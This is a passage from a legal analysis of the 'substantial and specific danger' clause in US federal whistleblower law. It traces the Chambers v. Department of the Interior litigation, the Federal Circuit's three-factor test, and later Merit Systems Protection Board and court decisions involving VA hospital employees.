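The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* added subsection 2302(f), which lists facts that cannot take a disclosure outside the law's protection. These include who received the disclosure, whether the information was already public, and the employee's motive, so a judge can no longer deny protection because a safety manager resented losing her duties. Employees also keep protection if they made the disclosure orally, while off duty, or long after the events.

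Congress compromised on reports made in the normal course of duties. The employee had to show that the agency acted because of the disclosure and also that it had an improper, retaliatory motive. The Senate committee was thinking of auditors, whose managers must be able to judge them on how well they find and report wrongdoing. Since December 2017, this extra burden has applied only to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. Most engineers and doctors who report a hazard at work therefore face only the ordinary burden, though some inspectors may face the extra one.

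The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs also took seriously the worry about managers that the court had expressed in Frederick and Herman, but it thought judges could screen out frivolous claims in other ways, such as by requiring nonfrivolous allegations before any hearing and by imposing sanctions. It thought the court should have decided Horton, Willis and Meuwissen by asking whether the agency had punished the employee because of the disclosure. This is a good answer to rules that deny protection because of who received a disclosure or what the employee's job was. It helps an employee like Herman less, because he lost for failing to make the nonfrivolous allegations that the committee would still require.

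Section 110 of the Act comes closest to the broad reading. It protects an employee who reports censorship of research, analysis or technical information, which the Act defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress" such material. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship "is or will cause" a breach of law or another listed wrong, such as a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. For example, if managers order a government chemist to delete test results on a contaminated water supply, the chemist can report the order before anyone falls ill, as long as the chemist reasonably believes that deleting the results will create such a danger.

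The Senate committee thought that existing law might already protect these reports as disclosures of a legal violation or an abuse of authority, but worried that uncertainty would discourage employees from making them. Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA* reproduces that part of the committee's report. Section 110 thus shows that Congress was willing to protect people who speak before the harm occurs, but Congress kept the old threshold, and the word "will" is more demanding than "may".

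### The two adjectives Congress kept

Defenders of the narrow reading can strongly reply to anyone who relies on the 2012 Act that Congress left "substantial and specific" unchanged, though it changed who can hear a disclosure, when and how an employee can make it, and what motives are acceptable. Congress also repeated the phrase in several new provisions, including section 110, the test of reasonable belief, and the exception for policy decisions in the new definition of "disclosure".

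The word "any" does not widen the danger category, because it applies to disclosures and to violations of law, not to dangers. In its 2010 report, MSPB had already told Congress that a disclosure about a physical danger outside any regulation could require "a rather immediate likelihood of harm" to be protected, while a disclosure about a minor breach of regulations would not. MSPB acknowledged that this might frustrate people who simply wanted to stop someone from getting hurt, but it made no recommendation, and Congress left the difference in place.

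The list in section 2302(f) supports the same reply. It covers the time that has passed since the events an employee describes, but not the time that may pass before the harm. Congress could have added an item protecting disclosures of dangers that had not yet injured anyone.

Supporters of the broad reading can fairly answer that no such line was necessary. By 2012 the Board had protected Braga and Miller without requiring an injury, and the Federal Circuit had sent Johnston's case back for a decision on the merits, so Congress may have seen no rule against early warnings to overturn. Its silence could mean that it approved of those cases, but it could equally mean that it approved of Herman, which the Senate committee cited without criticising how that decision treated the danger.

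The reply therefore refutes the claim that Congress lowered the danger threshold in 2012, but it does not raise the threshold. An employee who warns of a future accident still has to rely on the word "danger", the 1978 committee's example of a nuclear engineer, and a small number of decisions, most of which depended on how much detail the employee gave.

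## Chambers v. Department of the Interior and the three-factor test

The level of detail in the disclosures also decided the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. Her case produced the test that judges now use for disclosures of danger. In late 2003 she told a newspaper reporter and a congressional staffer that she had too few officers to keep the public safe, and the Department of the Interior removed her in July 2004. The Board ruled against her twice, and the Federal Circuit sent the case back twice, before the Board ordered the department to reinstate her in January 2011.

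### The interview and the email

The Park Police, a force of about 620 within Interior's National Park Service, guards monuments and patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. Chambers took command in February 2002, after running the police department in Durham, North Carolina. At the time, officials wanted more officers on the National Mall to protect its monuments from terrorists. Rules that Interior adopted in spring 2003 required four officers outside the Washington Monument and the Lincoln and Jefferson memorials at all times, up from one or two. Congress had more than doubled the force's budget since 1999, and the White House budget office decided not to ask for more until the force controlled its costs and defined its mission.

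On November 20, 2003, Chambers told a Washington Post reporter that she thought the new posts had left too few officers for everything else. She described more accidents on a parkway and drug dealers in small parks, and said she wanted the force to grow to about 1,400 officers. The article ran on December 2 under the headline "Park Police Duties Exceed Staffing", and the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2006) reproduces much of it. The day the article ran, Chambers emailed more examples of the shortage's effects to Deborah Weatherly, who worked for the House subcommittee that handled Interior's budget.

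That evening her supervisor, Park Service deputy director Donald Murphy, ordered her to give no more interviews without clearance. Three days later he put her on paid leave, and on December 17 he proposed to remove her on six charges. Paul Hoffman, a deputy assistant secretary at Interior, upheld all six the following July.

| Charge | What became of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper budget communications with a House staffer | The administrative judge rejected it |
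| 2. Public remarks about security on the Mall, in parks and on parkways | The Federal Circuit struck it down in 2010 |
| 3. Disclosing budget deliberations to a reporter | Stood |
| 4. Improper lobbying | The administrative judge rejected it |
| 5. Failing to carry out a supervisor's instructions, on three occasions | Stood |
| 6. Failing to follow the chain of command | Stood |

Charges 5 and 6 concerned events between March and early September 2003, well before the interview. Interior had not disciplined her for any of them at the time.

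### What the Board got wrong in 2006

The administrative judge found that Chambers had disclosed nothing the law protects. According to *Appellant Teresa C. Chambers' Petition for Review of Initial Decision* (2004), the judge held that she had identified no danger to "any particular person, place or thing", the Board's wording from Sazinski. Chambers replied in the petition that the only details missing were the names and places that terrorists and criminals would target, which only a psychic could supply in advance. This was a fair answer about terrorism, but it understated her case, because she had named a particular place, the Baltimore-Washington Parkway. Her remark about that road eventually won the argument.

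The judge also thought that any fault by management was debatable, or at most simple negligence "with no element of blatancy". Chambers objected that no such requirement applies to dangers. In September 2006 the Board upheld her removal by two votes to one, repeating the judge's mistake in a different form. It borrowed the gross mismanagement test from *White*, which protects an employee who criticises a lawful policy only if reasonable people could not debate whether the policy is wrong. The Board asserted in a footnote, without giving a reason, that the test was "equally applicable" to public safety.

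Chambers could not pass that test, because two years after the attacks of September 2001 nobody could reasonably call guarding the monuments illegitimate. But the test applies only to the quality of the decision, not to its effects. Moving patrols from a parkway to the Mall can endanger drivers on the parkway even if reasonable people disagree about the decision.

The Board had trouble explaining why Braga, the body armour designer, had won. It wrote that nothing in his case showed that policymakers had studied the risk and accepted it, as they had in Chambers's. Sapin, who dissented, pointed out that the Braga decision contains no information about how carefully the Army had set its standard for the armour. The Board evidently had not thought this mattered in 1992. Sapin also anticipated the court's objection to borrowing the test.

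### The three factors

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Chambers 2008), decided in February 2008, the Federal Circuit held that the Board had "improperly blended" gross mismanagement with danger to public safety. The statute lists them separately, so a disclosure can fail as a report of mismanagement and still qualify as a report of danger. The court wrote that Chambers had disagreed with a policy but had also "potentially disclosed a danger to public safety" that resulted from it.

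To help the Board decide whether she had, the court set out three factors:

1. **Likelihood.** If the danger could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions", the disclosure should not be protected.
2. **Timing.** Harm that is likely "in the immediate or near future" favours protection much more than harm likely only in the distant future.
3. **Consequences.** The court described this factor as the nature of the harm.

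The court said that the likelihood and timing of the harm affect how specific the danger is, and that the consequences affect how substantial it is. The link between likelihood and specificity isn't obvious, since an engineer can describe a very improbable accident in great detail. It makes more sense as a point about evidence, because an employee who can explain why harm is likely, and roughly when it would happen, usually has particular facts to offer.

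The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, so a danger that completely lacks specificity does not qualify, however terrible its consequences. In the 2009 hospital case whose outcome depended on Meuwissen, the judge had not decided whether the threat was substantial, so the Merit Systems Protection Board considered that question separately. Citing Chambers 2008, it held that possible injury to hospital staff was serious enough.

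The court did not say how much weight each factor carries or how likely harm must be. It introduced the factors as examples from "a variety of factors", so a judge may consider others. The court did not apply them to Chambers, and left the Board to decide whether her statements were protected. Apart from that whistleblowing claim, it upheld the four remaining charges and the penalty.

Judge Haldane Mayer dissented in part. He agreed that the Board had confused two categories and that a legitimate policy can create a danger employees may disclose. But he thought the Board had reached the right answer, because Chambers's warnings about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors" were "patently unspecific". He expected her removal to stand whatever the Board decided about her disclosures, and called the remand "merely an academic exercise".

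His description fits her fears about an attack on a monument but not her concerns about the parkway, where the danger came from traffic and she had said how many officers it was short.

### One parkway, two officers

By the time the case returned to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the Board had only two members, Neil McPhie and Mary Rose, who had formed the 2006 majority that found none of Chambers's statements protected. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2009), they upheld her removal again but disagreed about why. Rose still found none of the statements protected, while McPhie now found that several were. He would still have ruled for Interior because he believed it would have removed her even without those statements.

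McPhie's change of mind is good evidence that the new test made a difference, because the statements and the hearing record were the same as in 2006 and only the legal question had changed.

Chambers appealed again, and in April 2010 the Federal Circuit agreed with McPhie about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway (Chambers 2010). She had told the reporter that accidents had increased on the parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The judges found that more accidents are a serious danger to the public. The harm was certain because it had already happened, and her account gave a definite cause, the cut from four officers to two.

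The court also found it reasonable to believe that the cut had led to the accidents. Chambers was an expert in public safety who knew the road, and Murphy had acknowledged at the hearing that police staffing on highways could affect traffic safety. The court required only a reasonable belief about the cause and did not ask her to rule out other explanations, such as heavier traffic or worse weather.

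Chambers did not need accident figures either. The Post had reported 706 accidents on the parkway from January to October 2003, more than in any of the previous four full years, but it attributed the figures to "police". McPhie left them out because nobody had shown that they came from Chambers. Without them, her statement consists of a named road, a rise in accidents and two staffing numbers, which is much less detail than Julie Johnston gave about the weapons exercises in her case. Chambers probably needed less because she described harm that had already occurred.

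### How one statement brought down the charge

Charge 2 had one specification, which is the part of a disciplinary notice that describes what the employee did wrong. It quoted three passages from the article: the parkway accidents, the lack of officers to protect "green spaces", and a plan to post 20 unarmed guards around the monuments.

McPhie thought the remarks about the guards were unprotected and could support charge 2 by themselves, so the Board could set aside the protected remarks and uphold the rest of the charge. Murphy had testified that the staffing information came from a document marked "law enforcement sensitive" and that releasing it put officers at risk.

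The Federal Circuit held that the Board may not split a charge in that way. An agency must describe the alleged misconduct clearly enough for the employee to answer it, and then prove what it described. The court relied on *Burroughs v. Department of the Army* (1990), under which an agency that fails to prove one element of a charge loses the entire charge. Interior had put all three passages into one charge. Since an agency may not discipline anyone for a protected disclosure, the parkway statement could not be misconduct, and the whole charge failed.

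The ruling also barred Interior from relying on anything in charge 2 when arguing about the penalty, even remarks that might have supported a proper charge of their own.

This part of Chambers 2010 is more about how charges are drafted than what danger means. If Interior had listed the remark about the guards as a separate specification, it might well have saved charge 2, because the Board can uphold a charge when an agency proves only some of several specifications. Agency lawyers can now avoid the problem by listing each remark separately, so an employee can't count on one protected remark to protect the rest of an interview.

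Charge 3 accused Chambers of telling the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year. She argued that the figure was part of her overall warning, since a lack of money caused the staff shortage that created the danger. The court rejected this argument and upheld the charge, because she had alleged no substantial or specific danger in connection with the budget numbers and admitted that they disclosed none in isolation.

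### The statements one by one

The court needed only the parkway statement to dispose of charge 2, so it did not rule on the rest. A Board with two new members, Susan Grundmann and Anne Wagner, did so in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), or Chambers 2011. It followed McPhie's 2009 analysis closely, often in the same words. (The opinions number the earlier rulings differently: Chambers 2008 is "Chambers I" in this one and "Chambers II" in the court's 2010 opinion.)

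The table includes the parkway statement, on which the court had already ruled.

| Statement | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **To the reporter** | | |
| Accidents are up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often has two officers instead of four | Protected | The harm had happened, and she gave its cause |
| Residents complain that drug dealers are again taking over smaller parks | Protected | A serious consequence of moving patrols had already appeared |
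| Safety in parks is declining, and there are "not enough of us to go around" | Protected | These remarks summed up the more specific ones |
| Many officers work 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | Unprotected | She gave no example of a tired officer or of resulting harm |
| Her "greatest fear" is "harm or death" to a visitor or employee, or missing "a key thing" at a monument | Unprotected | The fear was vague, and no specific facts supported it |
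| **In the email to Weatherly** | | |
| With two officers on the George Washington Parkway, "we have had to turn our backs on drunk drivers" | Protected | She named the cause of a danger that already existed |
| People who travel on the parkways are "in jeopardy" | Protected | This summed up the remark about drunk drivers |
| The best-known parks are "in jeopardy", and the Park Service is less able to protect monuments and visitors | Unprotected | Too general |
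| The staffing crisis "will almost surely" cost lives or destroy a national symbol | Unprotected | Speculative, with no facts by which to judge the prediction |

The statement about drunk drivers comes closest to an early warning. Chambers did not report that any driver the police had ignored had hit someone. The Board protected the statement because letting suspected drunk drivers go itself endangered other drivers and pedestrians. An employee who can show that a safeguard has stopped working may therefore have a protected disclosure before anyone is hurt.

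The police explanation also made clear to anyone reading the email how the staffing level created this danger. An arrest would have taken both officers off the road, so a patrol of two could not stop a drunk driver without leaving the parkway unpatrolled. Chambers's remark about 12-hour shifts did not show how they created a danger. The Board accepted that long shifts might tire officers and make them less effective, but she had not described any lapse.

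#### How general statements gained protection

Some of the protected remarks are as vague as the complaint about the EPA in the Senate's 1978 example. "Declining safety in parks" identifies no hazard. McPhie had explained in 2009 that he would not protect such a remark in isolation, but that judges should consider each statement in context. The new Board protected the remark about parks because Chambers had supported it with an example, the return of the drug dealers.

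In one sentence of her email, Chambers told Weatherly that the best-known parks were in jeopardy and that people travelling on the parkways were too. The two claims are equally general, but the Board protected only the one about travellers, because the drunk drivers were evidence for it.

A specific fact does not support a general statement that goes beyond what the fact shows. Chambers had mentioned drug dealers in the parks, but the Board did not think their presence was a reasonable basis for predicting a visitor's death. It considered "declining safety" a fair summary of her evidence but "harm or death" an exaggeration. The method also does not apply to statements about subjects other than safety, such as her budget figure.

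The Board's treatment of Chambers's prediction of lost lives is harder to defend. The Board wrote that she had given no additional information by which to judge the prediction, but the same email said that drunk drivers were going free on a busy parkway, which is some evidence that people might die. The ruling makes more sense if the Board read the prediction as being about the monuments, the main subject of that part of the email.

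The 2011 Board also seems to have been slightly more careful than McPhie about what counts as a danger. Chambers had told the reporter that "homeless people and drug dealers" were taking over parks. McPhie counted both as serious dangers to public safety, but the Board mentioned only the drug dealing in explaining why the statement was protected. It did not explain the omission, but homeless people sleeping in a park do not obviously endanger anybody.

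#### What she said and what she knew

Chambers got no protection for warning of the gravest harm she described, the destruction of a monument with people inside or nearby. Nobody doubted that the harm from an attack would be substantial, so the claim must have failed on specificity. The Board thought that the force's staffing could fall low enough to make predictions of disaster reasonable, but found nothing in her statements to show that she reasonably believed it had fallen that far.

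The words "in her statements" matter because Chambers had better grounds for her fear than appeared in the article or the email. In September 2003, Interior's inspector general had reported "grave concerns" for security and public safety at the monuments, and an assistant secretary later testified that a terrorist attack on them was "a real risk". In her 2006 dissent, Sapin cited both as evidence that Chambers's beliefs were reasonable, and would have protected her statements about the monuments along with the rest.

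Sapin's approach fits the reasonable belief test, which does not require the employee to recite every fact behind the belief. But the statute protects a disclosure of information, and readers of the Post learned only that the chief was afraid. A warning is less useful without its factual basis. The inspector general's reports would not have settled the matter either, since they described the threat but also criticised how the force managed its existing resources.

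The Board did not discuss this choice openly. An employee is safer if the warning includes the facts that make the harm likely, because a judge may not look for them elsewhere.

### Why the agency could not keep her out

Chambers won her job back even though the Board left three misconduct charges (3, 5 and 6) in place. Interior lost because it could not prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted on those charges if she had not made her disclosures. *Teresa Chambers Restored as Chief of the U.S. Park Police*, a press release from her lawyers' organisation, PEER, wrongly described the Board as throwing out the "final four charges". The Board left three of them in place, and the court had already removed the other, charge 2.

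The Merit Systems Protection Board and the court had earlier upheld the charges on a preponderance of the evidence, deferring to the administrative judge's view of which witnesses to believe. The Board could still call the evidence weak because it now applied the higher standard and asked what evidence Interior had, or could have found by a proper investigation, when it acted. It went through the charges in detail using the Carr factors.

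On charge 3, Chambers said that the reporter had asked how much money she needed and that the Post had turned her answer into a budget request. An article by the same reporter four days later supported her account by describing the $8 million as the amount she "needed". Murphy conceded that officials may state publicly what resources they need. Hoffman never tried to establish what the reporter had asked and called the question "irrelevant".

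Charge 5, which was even weaker on one point, accused Chambers of ignoring an order from Murphy to cooperate with a department lawyer who was looking into a police stand-off with a man on a tractor. When Hoffman interviewed him, Murphy did not recall speaking to Chambers directly about the matter and said his memory was failing him. He never provided the written account Hoffman requested.

The other two instances in charge 5 concerned an order to lend a member of her staff to another office and an order to have two deputies take psychological tests. Emails from the time suggested that Murphy had handled both largely himself and was satisfied with her part in them. Charge 6 accused her of going over his head to get the staff transfer stopped. The deputy secretary who took her call agreed with her and cancelled the transfer. He told investigators that her direct approach was "unusual" but did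 not call it improper.

The timing counted heavily against Interior. In August 2003, Murphy was angry about the cancelled transfer and called Chambers insubordinate and her intentions "nefarious", but he took no disciplinary action for more than three months. On the day the Post article appeared, he read it by noon and had a personnel official begin drafting disciplinary papers. The official stayed until eight that evening to work on them.

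In 2009, McPhie had drawn the opposite conclusion from the August email. He thought it showed that relations were already bad, so the article could not have been the main cause of the removal. The 2011 Board's inference is stronger, because Murphy could have started proceedings in September if he thought the August conduct deserved removal, but he waited until Chambers had embarrassed the department in public.

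The members also disagreed about Murphy's concern for the budget. McPhie accepted that Murphy acted because Chambers's comments were upsetting Congress and might cost the Park Service money, but he treated this as unconnected with safety. The later Board saw it as a motive to retaliate. Chambers's warnings were about the effects of too little money and staff, so anybody who wanted to stop her complaining about resources had reason to stop the safety warnings too. Weatherly had told Murphy that Congress had been generous and that she could not understand why the department couldn't control its senior staff. Murphy put Chambers on leave the day after Weatherly emailed him about the press reports.

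In her 2004 petition, Chambers also alleged that the department had offered not to bring the charges if she let Murphy screen her future interviews with the press and Congress. The Board did not discuss this allegation. If it is true, the department can hardly have thought that her conduct in the summer made her unfit to be chief.

Interior offered no evidence that it had treated employees who were not whistleblowers the same way. Few federal employees run a police force, so close comparisons may have been hard to find. The Board still counted the lack of evidence against the department, because agencies control the records of how they have treated other employees.

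Hoffman's testimony further weakened the agency's case. He said he would still have removed her if fewer than all six charges had stood. He then said that charges 2, 3 and 5 together warranted removal, and that without those three he would probably have proposed a suspension and perhaps a less responsible job. The Federal Circuit found this testimony ambiguous in 2010. Charge 2 no longer stood, and the Board read the testimony as an admission that he needed all three charges to justify removal.

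The transcript is less conclusive than the Board suggested. But Interior had the burden of proof, and it could not meet that burden with an ambiguous answer from the man who made the decision.

Even Rose, who had found nothing protected in 2009, agreed that the department had not met its burden. She believed it "could have supported" a removal, and she found it extraordinary for the head of a police force to oppose the administration's plans in public. Chambers could challenge her removal only because nobody had classified her post as policy-making before appointing her, so she had the same appeal rights as an ordinary civil servant.

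The Board ordered Interior to reinstate her, effective July 10, 2004, and to give her back pay with interest. The department said it would comply and not appeal, according to Federal Legal Corner, a series of commentaries on federal employment cases.

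## How likely, how soon and how specific the harm must be

The Board that reinstated Chambers ruled on her statements one at a time. It did not say how likely or how soon harm must be for a warning to be protected. The narrow and broad readings differ most clearly on those two points, and lawyers on both sides can quote Chambers 2008.

### Two formulas from one opinion

Agencies can quote the summary of Herman in Chambers 2008, which leaves unprotected a danger "only potentially arising in the future". The Eleventh Circuit's *Abrahamsen v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021) cites the same opinion for a more generous test that employees can quote, which asks whether harm is "likely to result in the reasonably foreseeable future".

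Taken literally, the two formulas conflict. The first would exclude every warning, including the one from the Senate committee's reactor engineer, because harm that has not happened yet is always potential. The second would protect some warnings.

Most of the conflict disappears if we emphasize "potentially". The summary then excludes harm that is merely possible, while the other formula protects warnings of harm that is likely. Herman's warning was of the first kind, because Herman said that somebody might fail to do their job but gave no reason to expect it.

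Likelihood explains the results in both Herman and Johnston, so it reconciles them better than a distinction between the danger and the harm. Under that distinction, a cracked valve is a danger today, even if it does not burst until next year. At Herman's prison camp, the suicide watch room was available, and a danger would arise only if the hospital later refused an inmate. The distinction fits the statute's wording, but it fits Johnston's case less well. Her supervisors had only proposed the staffing change when she first objected to it, and the Federal Circuit still thought her claim deserved a hearing.

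Recent decisions follow the likelihood version, including the Eleventh Circuit's in 2021 and the 2017 decision on detecting nuclear blasts, which depended on whether harm was "more than a possibility". Judges still cite Herman, but they tend to use it to reject speculation or trivial complaints, and they do not exclude harm just because it lies in the future.

No court has set a numerical probability for "likely" or a time limit for "reasonably foreseeable". Under the Chambers factors, harm must meet a minimum likelihood, but its timing is a matter of degree. A judge who treats the foreseeable-future formula as the whole test also makes timing a minimum requirement.

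That could matter for a chemical that will almost certainly give workers cancer in thirty years. The harm is easy to foresee but far off, so the formula's wording would allow protection, while the timing factor would count against it.

### Near misses and foreseeable deaths

Most decisions applying the factors to patients and staff involve the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system. These decisions show more clearly than the formulas how much evidence judges want that harm is likely.

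In *Wadhwa v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2009), the Merit Systems Protection Board found that Dom Wadhwa, a doctor at the Philadelphia VA hospital, had met the danger standard with evidence of threats alone. A patient had walked uninvited into his examination room and threatened him. In July 2006 Wadhwa wrote to the department's inspector general about the hospital's security. The examination rooms had no panic buttons or second exits, and the furniture was arranged so that a patient could pin a doctor against the wall. Patients' charts had no warnings about potential violence.

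Wadhwa linked these gaps to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened him or a colleague with serious injury. The Board found the link reasonable, which made the danger specific. Near misses like these are good evidence of likelihood, because they show that the feared event does occur and that existing precautions do not prevent it.

Managers moved him to another section six months after the letter, but he still lost because the Board accepted that they would have moved him even without it. The new section had a backlog, patients had complained about him, and he had asked not to go back to working for the director of his old clinic.

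Anil Parikh, a doctor at the Jesse Brown VA hospital in Chicago, told members of the congressional committees that oversee the VA that patients were waiting too long for care, receiving wrong diagnoses and being placed in the wrong parts of the hospital. An administrative judge held that he had no reasonable belief that he was disclosing a substantial and specific danger. The Merit Systems Protection Board disagreed in January 2011. It called the possible harm "severe" and thought that patients could die, according to a legal column in FEDweek, a publication for federal employees.

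The department had removed Parikh because his disclosures contained confidential patient information. It argued that the federal health privacy law known as HIPAA, the Privacy Act and its own policy prohibited the disclosures. The Board held that both statutes allow such disclosures to congressional committees with authority over the subject, and that the policy was not a law that could take away protection. Although some of his other disclosures were unprotected, the evidence about the department's reasons conflicted, so the department did not meet its burden of proof and the Board reversed the removal.

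The ruling on records also helps employees meet the specificity requirement. A doctor who must leave out all patient information can offer little more than a general complaint about delays, much like the EPA employee's complaint in the Senate report.

### Whether anyone must have been harmed

The Board applied the standard more strictly in the case that led to the Federal Circuit's *Hessami v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2020). Negar Hessami was chief of pharmacy at the VA hospital in Martinsburg, West Virginia, when the first drugs that cure hepatitis C came on the market. In late 2014 and early 2015 she complained about a doctor who kept prescribing an older pair of drugs after the regional office had recommended newer ones. He also kept some patients on the older drugs for longer than the usual 12 weeks.

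Much of her complaint was about money. The older pair cost about $52,000 a month for each patient, while the newer treatments cost $8,000 or $14,000. But she also said the doctor was exposing patients to a needless risk of side effects and adverse reactions.

The hospital suspended and later demoted her. The Board dismissed her appeal without reaching the merits, partly because she had not identified any patient whom the prescriptions had harmed. It relied heavily on the hospital's witnesses, one of whom said nobody had ever been concerned about patient safety.

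The Federal Circuit vacated the dismissal in a precedential opinion, holding that the Board may not prefer the agency's version of events at the first stage. The court also found that Hessami had nonfrivolously alleged a danger to public health, according to a summary of *Hessami v. MSPB* on the legal research site Midpage.

An employee can therefore get a hearing by describing an increased risk, without naming a victim. Hessami does not establish that a longer course of drugs is a substantial danger. At a hearing, the hospital could still present evidence of good clinical reasons for the longer courses, as its witnesses had said.

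### A small risk to each patient

Charles Abrahamsen, a surgeon at the Bay Pines VA hospital in Florida, had a six-day hearing with 13 witnesses and lost on every disclosure.

One of them concerned the timing of surgery. Abrahamsen operated on a patient on Labor Day in 2013, and the next day his supervisor told him, "You have to stop operating on weekends." Abrahamsen replied that the decision was his, and that he would operate on a hip fracture after hours if he thought waiting endangered the patient. The Board thought nobody could reasonably take the remark as a ban on emergency operations, and that without a ban, any harm to future patients was "purely speculative".

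Abrahamsen's complaints about anaesthesia are a better test of the factors, because the possible harm was grave and published research supported him. He told colleagues that spinal anaesthesia was safer than general anaesthesia for hip and knee replacements. At a meeting about a patient who had died of a stroke after a hip replacement, he presented evidence that strokes were five times as common under general anaesthesia.

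The Board accepted that the medical literature generally supported a link with serious complications, including stroke. It denied protection largely because nobody disputed that the overall risk was "very, very low". Harm was unlikely even for a patient about to have a general anaesthetic. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the decision.

This reasoning depends on whether the judge considers the risk to one person or to a group. Suppose, for illustration, that general anaesthesia raises the risk of stroke from 1 in 5,000 operations to 5 in 5,000. Any one patient will almost certainly be fine, but one would expect four additional strokes over 5,000 operations, and in a large enough group some additional strokes are almost certain.

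The Chambers factors don't require judges to consider one patient at a time. In Chambers 2010, the Federal Circuit considered accidents on the whole Baltimore-Washington Parkway, although the risk to any single driver was very low. If the court had considered only that individual risk, Chambers's best statement might have failed too.

Abrahamsen is weak authority for the idea that a grave but rare harm can never qualify. Other facts support the result more firmly than the rarity of the harm does. Nobody disputed that general anaesthesia met the accepted standard of care. Abrahamsen believed that his colleagues used it for every hip and knee replacement, but testimony proved him wrong. He also had no evidence that it had caused the bad outcomes under discussion. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion is also unpublished, and the court reviewed only whether the Board had substantial evidence and had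 applied the law correctly.

### A danger that has passed

A disclosure can also fail to meet the standard because the danger has already passed. George Skrettas, a respiratory therapist at a VA hospital in Detroit, reported in July 2017 that the hospital had employed a therapist without proper credentials. That therapist had retired in December 2015. In a nonprecedential order, the Merit Systems Protection Board agreed with its administrative judge that the danger was neither substantial nor specific, because she no longer worked there.

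This is compatible with the Chambers rulings, which protect disclosures of harm that has already occurred. The parkway still had too few officers when Chambers described the accidents, so the accidents were evidence of a continuing danger. In Skrettas's case, the cause of the danger he reported was already gone, and the order mentions no patient whom the therapist had injured. His case would have been much stronger if he had known of patients who still needed treatment because of her mistakes.

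The Board protected the same disclosure as a report of lawbreaking, because Michigan's health code appeared to bar an unlicensed person from holding the job. Any violation would still be a violation after the employee responsible retired.

### One patient or the public

The Board has never read the statute's phrase "public health or safety" to require a threat to the general population. It protected a report of dust that only a few sandblasters breathed, and it held in Parikh that a danger to the patients of a single hospital could qualify.

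The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Agnes C. Collier v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2016) concerned a disclosure about only one patient. Collier was a nursing assistant at Jesse Brown, the hospital where Parikh had worked. In March 2012 she reported that a patient "was left in dried blood" after doctors threaded catheters into his arteries, and that a nurse had told her nothing would be done about it. The hospital dismissed her in July, during her probationary year.

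The administrative judge treated the whistleblower's allegations as describing a possible danger to "that patient's health and safety" and gave her a hearing. The Board agreed that the allegations involved potentially serious neglect. Neither the judge nor the Board objected that the danger was to one patient rather than to the public.

Collier lost on the facts. Staff had left the patient in his stained sheets because moving him could have restarted the bleeding. He did bleed that evening, but a nurse stopped the bleeding, and he went home the next day in stable condition. Collier later told OSC that the patient had been "bleeding profusely", but the judge gave more weight to her original report, which described only dried blood.

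Collier's expertise also counted against her, whereas in Johnston and Chambers professional knowledge made a prediction of harm more credible. The Board decided that somebody with her 16 years of experience would have known that dried blood was not dangerous after this procedure.

Because Collier lost and the decision in her case is nonprecedential, no binding decision settles whether danger to one patient is enough. If the danger is serious, it probably should be. Under the Sazinski rule, naming one person helps make a danger specific, so it would be odd if the same detail kept the danger from being public. A patient in a government hospital is also a member of the public, and neglect that endangers one patient will often endanger others.

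The counterargument is that judges could end up reviewing every disputed decision about a patient's care. Collier shows that they can deal with this by asking whether the patient was really in danger, without having to consider how many patients were at risk.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Federal Circuit has issued several whistleblower rulings since the summer of 2025 that mention the danger clause, but they add little to its meaning. In *Kulkarni v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2025), the court upheld a ruling on danger. Sayali and Abhijit Kulkarni, married VA doctors, gave medical opinions on veterans' disability claims. They raised concerns about their supervisor, their colleagues' competence and possible dangers to public health, and later complained that the department had lowered their place on the pay scale.

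The administrative judge found no nonfrivolous allegation, in part because some of the alleged disclosures recited the legal standard without any facts. The Board also expressly ruled that the danger they described was "too remote and speculative". In December 2025 the court found no error, but it did not discuss likelihood or timing. Its opinion is unreported and nonprecedential.

In *Craddock v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026), a nonprecedential Federal Circuit decision, Craddock, a nurse practitioner in a heart-testing unit in New Jersey, had told the inspector general about needless delays of 30 days or more in scheduling patients. Her complaint got past the first stage, but the law separately protects complaints to an inspector general, so the decision does not establish that a month's delay is a substantial and specific danger.

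The same administrative judge dismissed her reports that a technologist had left a "nuclear box" unmonitored and that imaging records contained errors. The Federal Circuit, citing Herman, agreed that reporting minor errors in records was not a disclosure "of significance". She lost the rest of her case because the VA had strong independent reasons for moving her. Several colleagues had accused her of harassment, and an investigation supported their accusations.

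Two further nonprecedential Federal Circuit rulings quote the danger clause without applying it. *Yomi v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2025) concerned a Navy technician who objected that managers would not explain why they had passed him over for a better post. In *Sanicola v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2026), a supply technician had reported colleagues' swearing and a refrigerator whose location broke storage rules. The administrative judge found both disclosures protected, but the technician lost because the department had dismissed her for speeding in a government vehicle.

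Sanicola could point to a rule in her dispute over a refrigerator, so the seriousness of the breach hardly mattered. Abrahamsen's case, which concerned research on strokes, required showing that harm was likely because the practice under discussion was lawful.

The employees in all four of these cases represented themselves, so judges have had few recent chances to hear a developed argument about how likely harm must be. A good lawyer whose client gave a well-documented warning could still argue for either reading.

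### Rare disasters and steady losses

Neither Chambers opinion explains whether very serious harm can make up for a low probability. This matters because an unlikely hazard can have the same expected death toll as a certain one. A hazard with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year (0.01 × 1,000), the same as a hazard that is certain to cause 10 extra deaths every year.

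The table assumes that the chance of a disaster is the same every year and does not depend on what happened before.

| | Rare disaster | Steady loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deaths in any one year | 1% | 100% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any deaths within 10 years | about 10% | 100% |
| Time until deaths become more likely than not | 69 years | Under a year |

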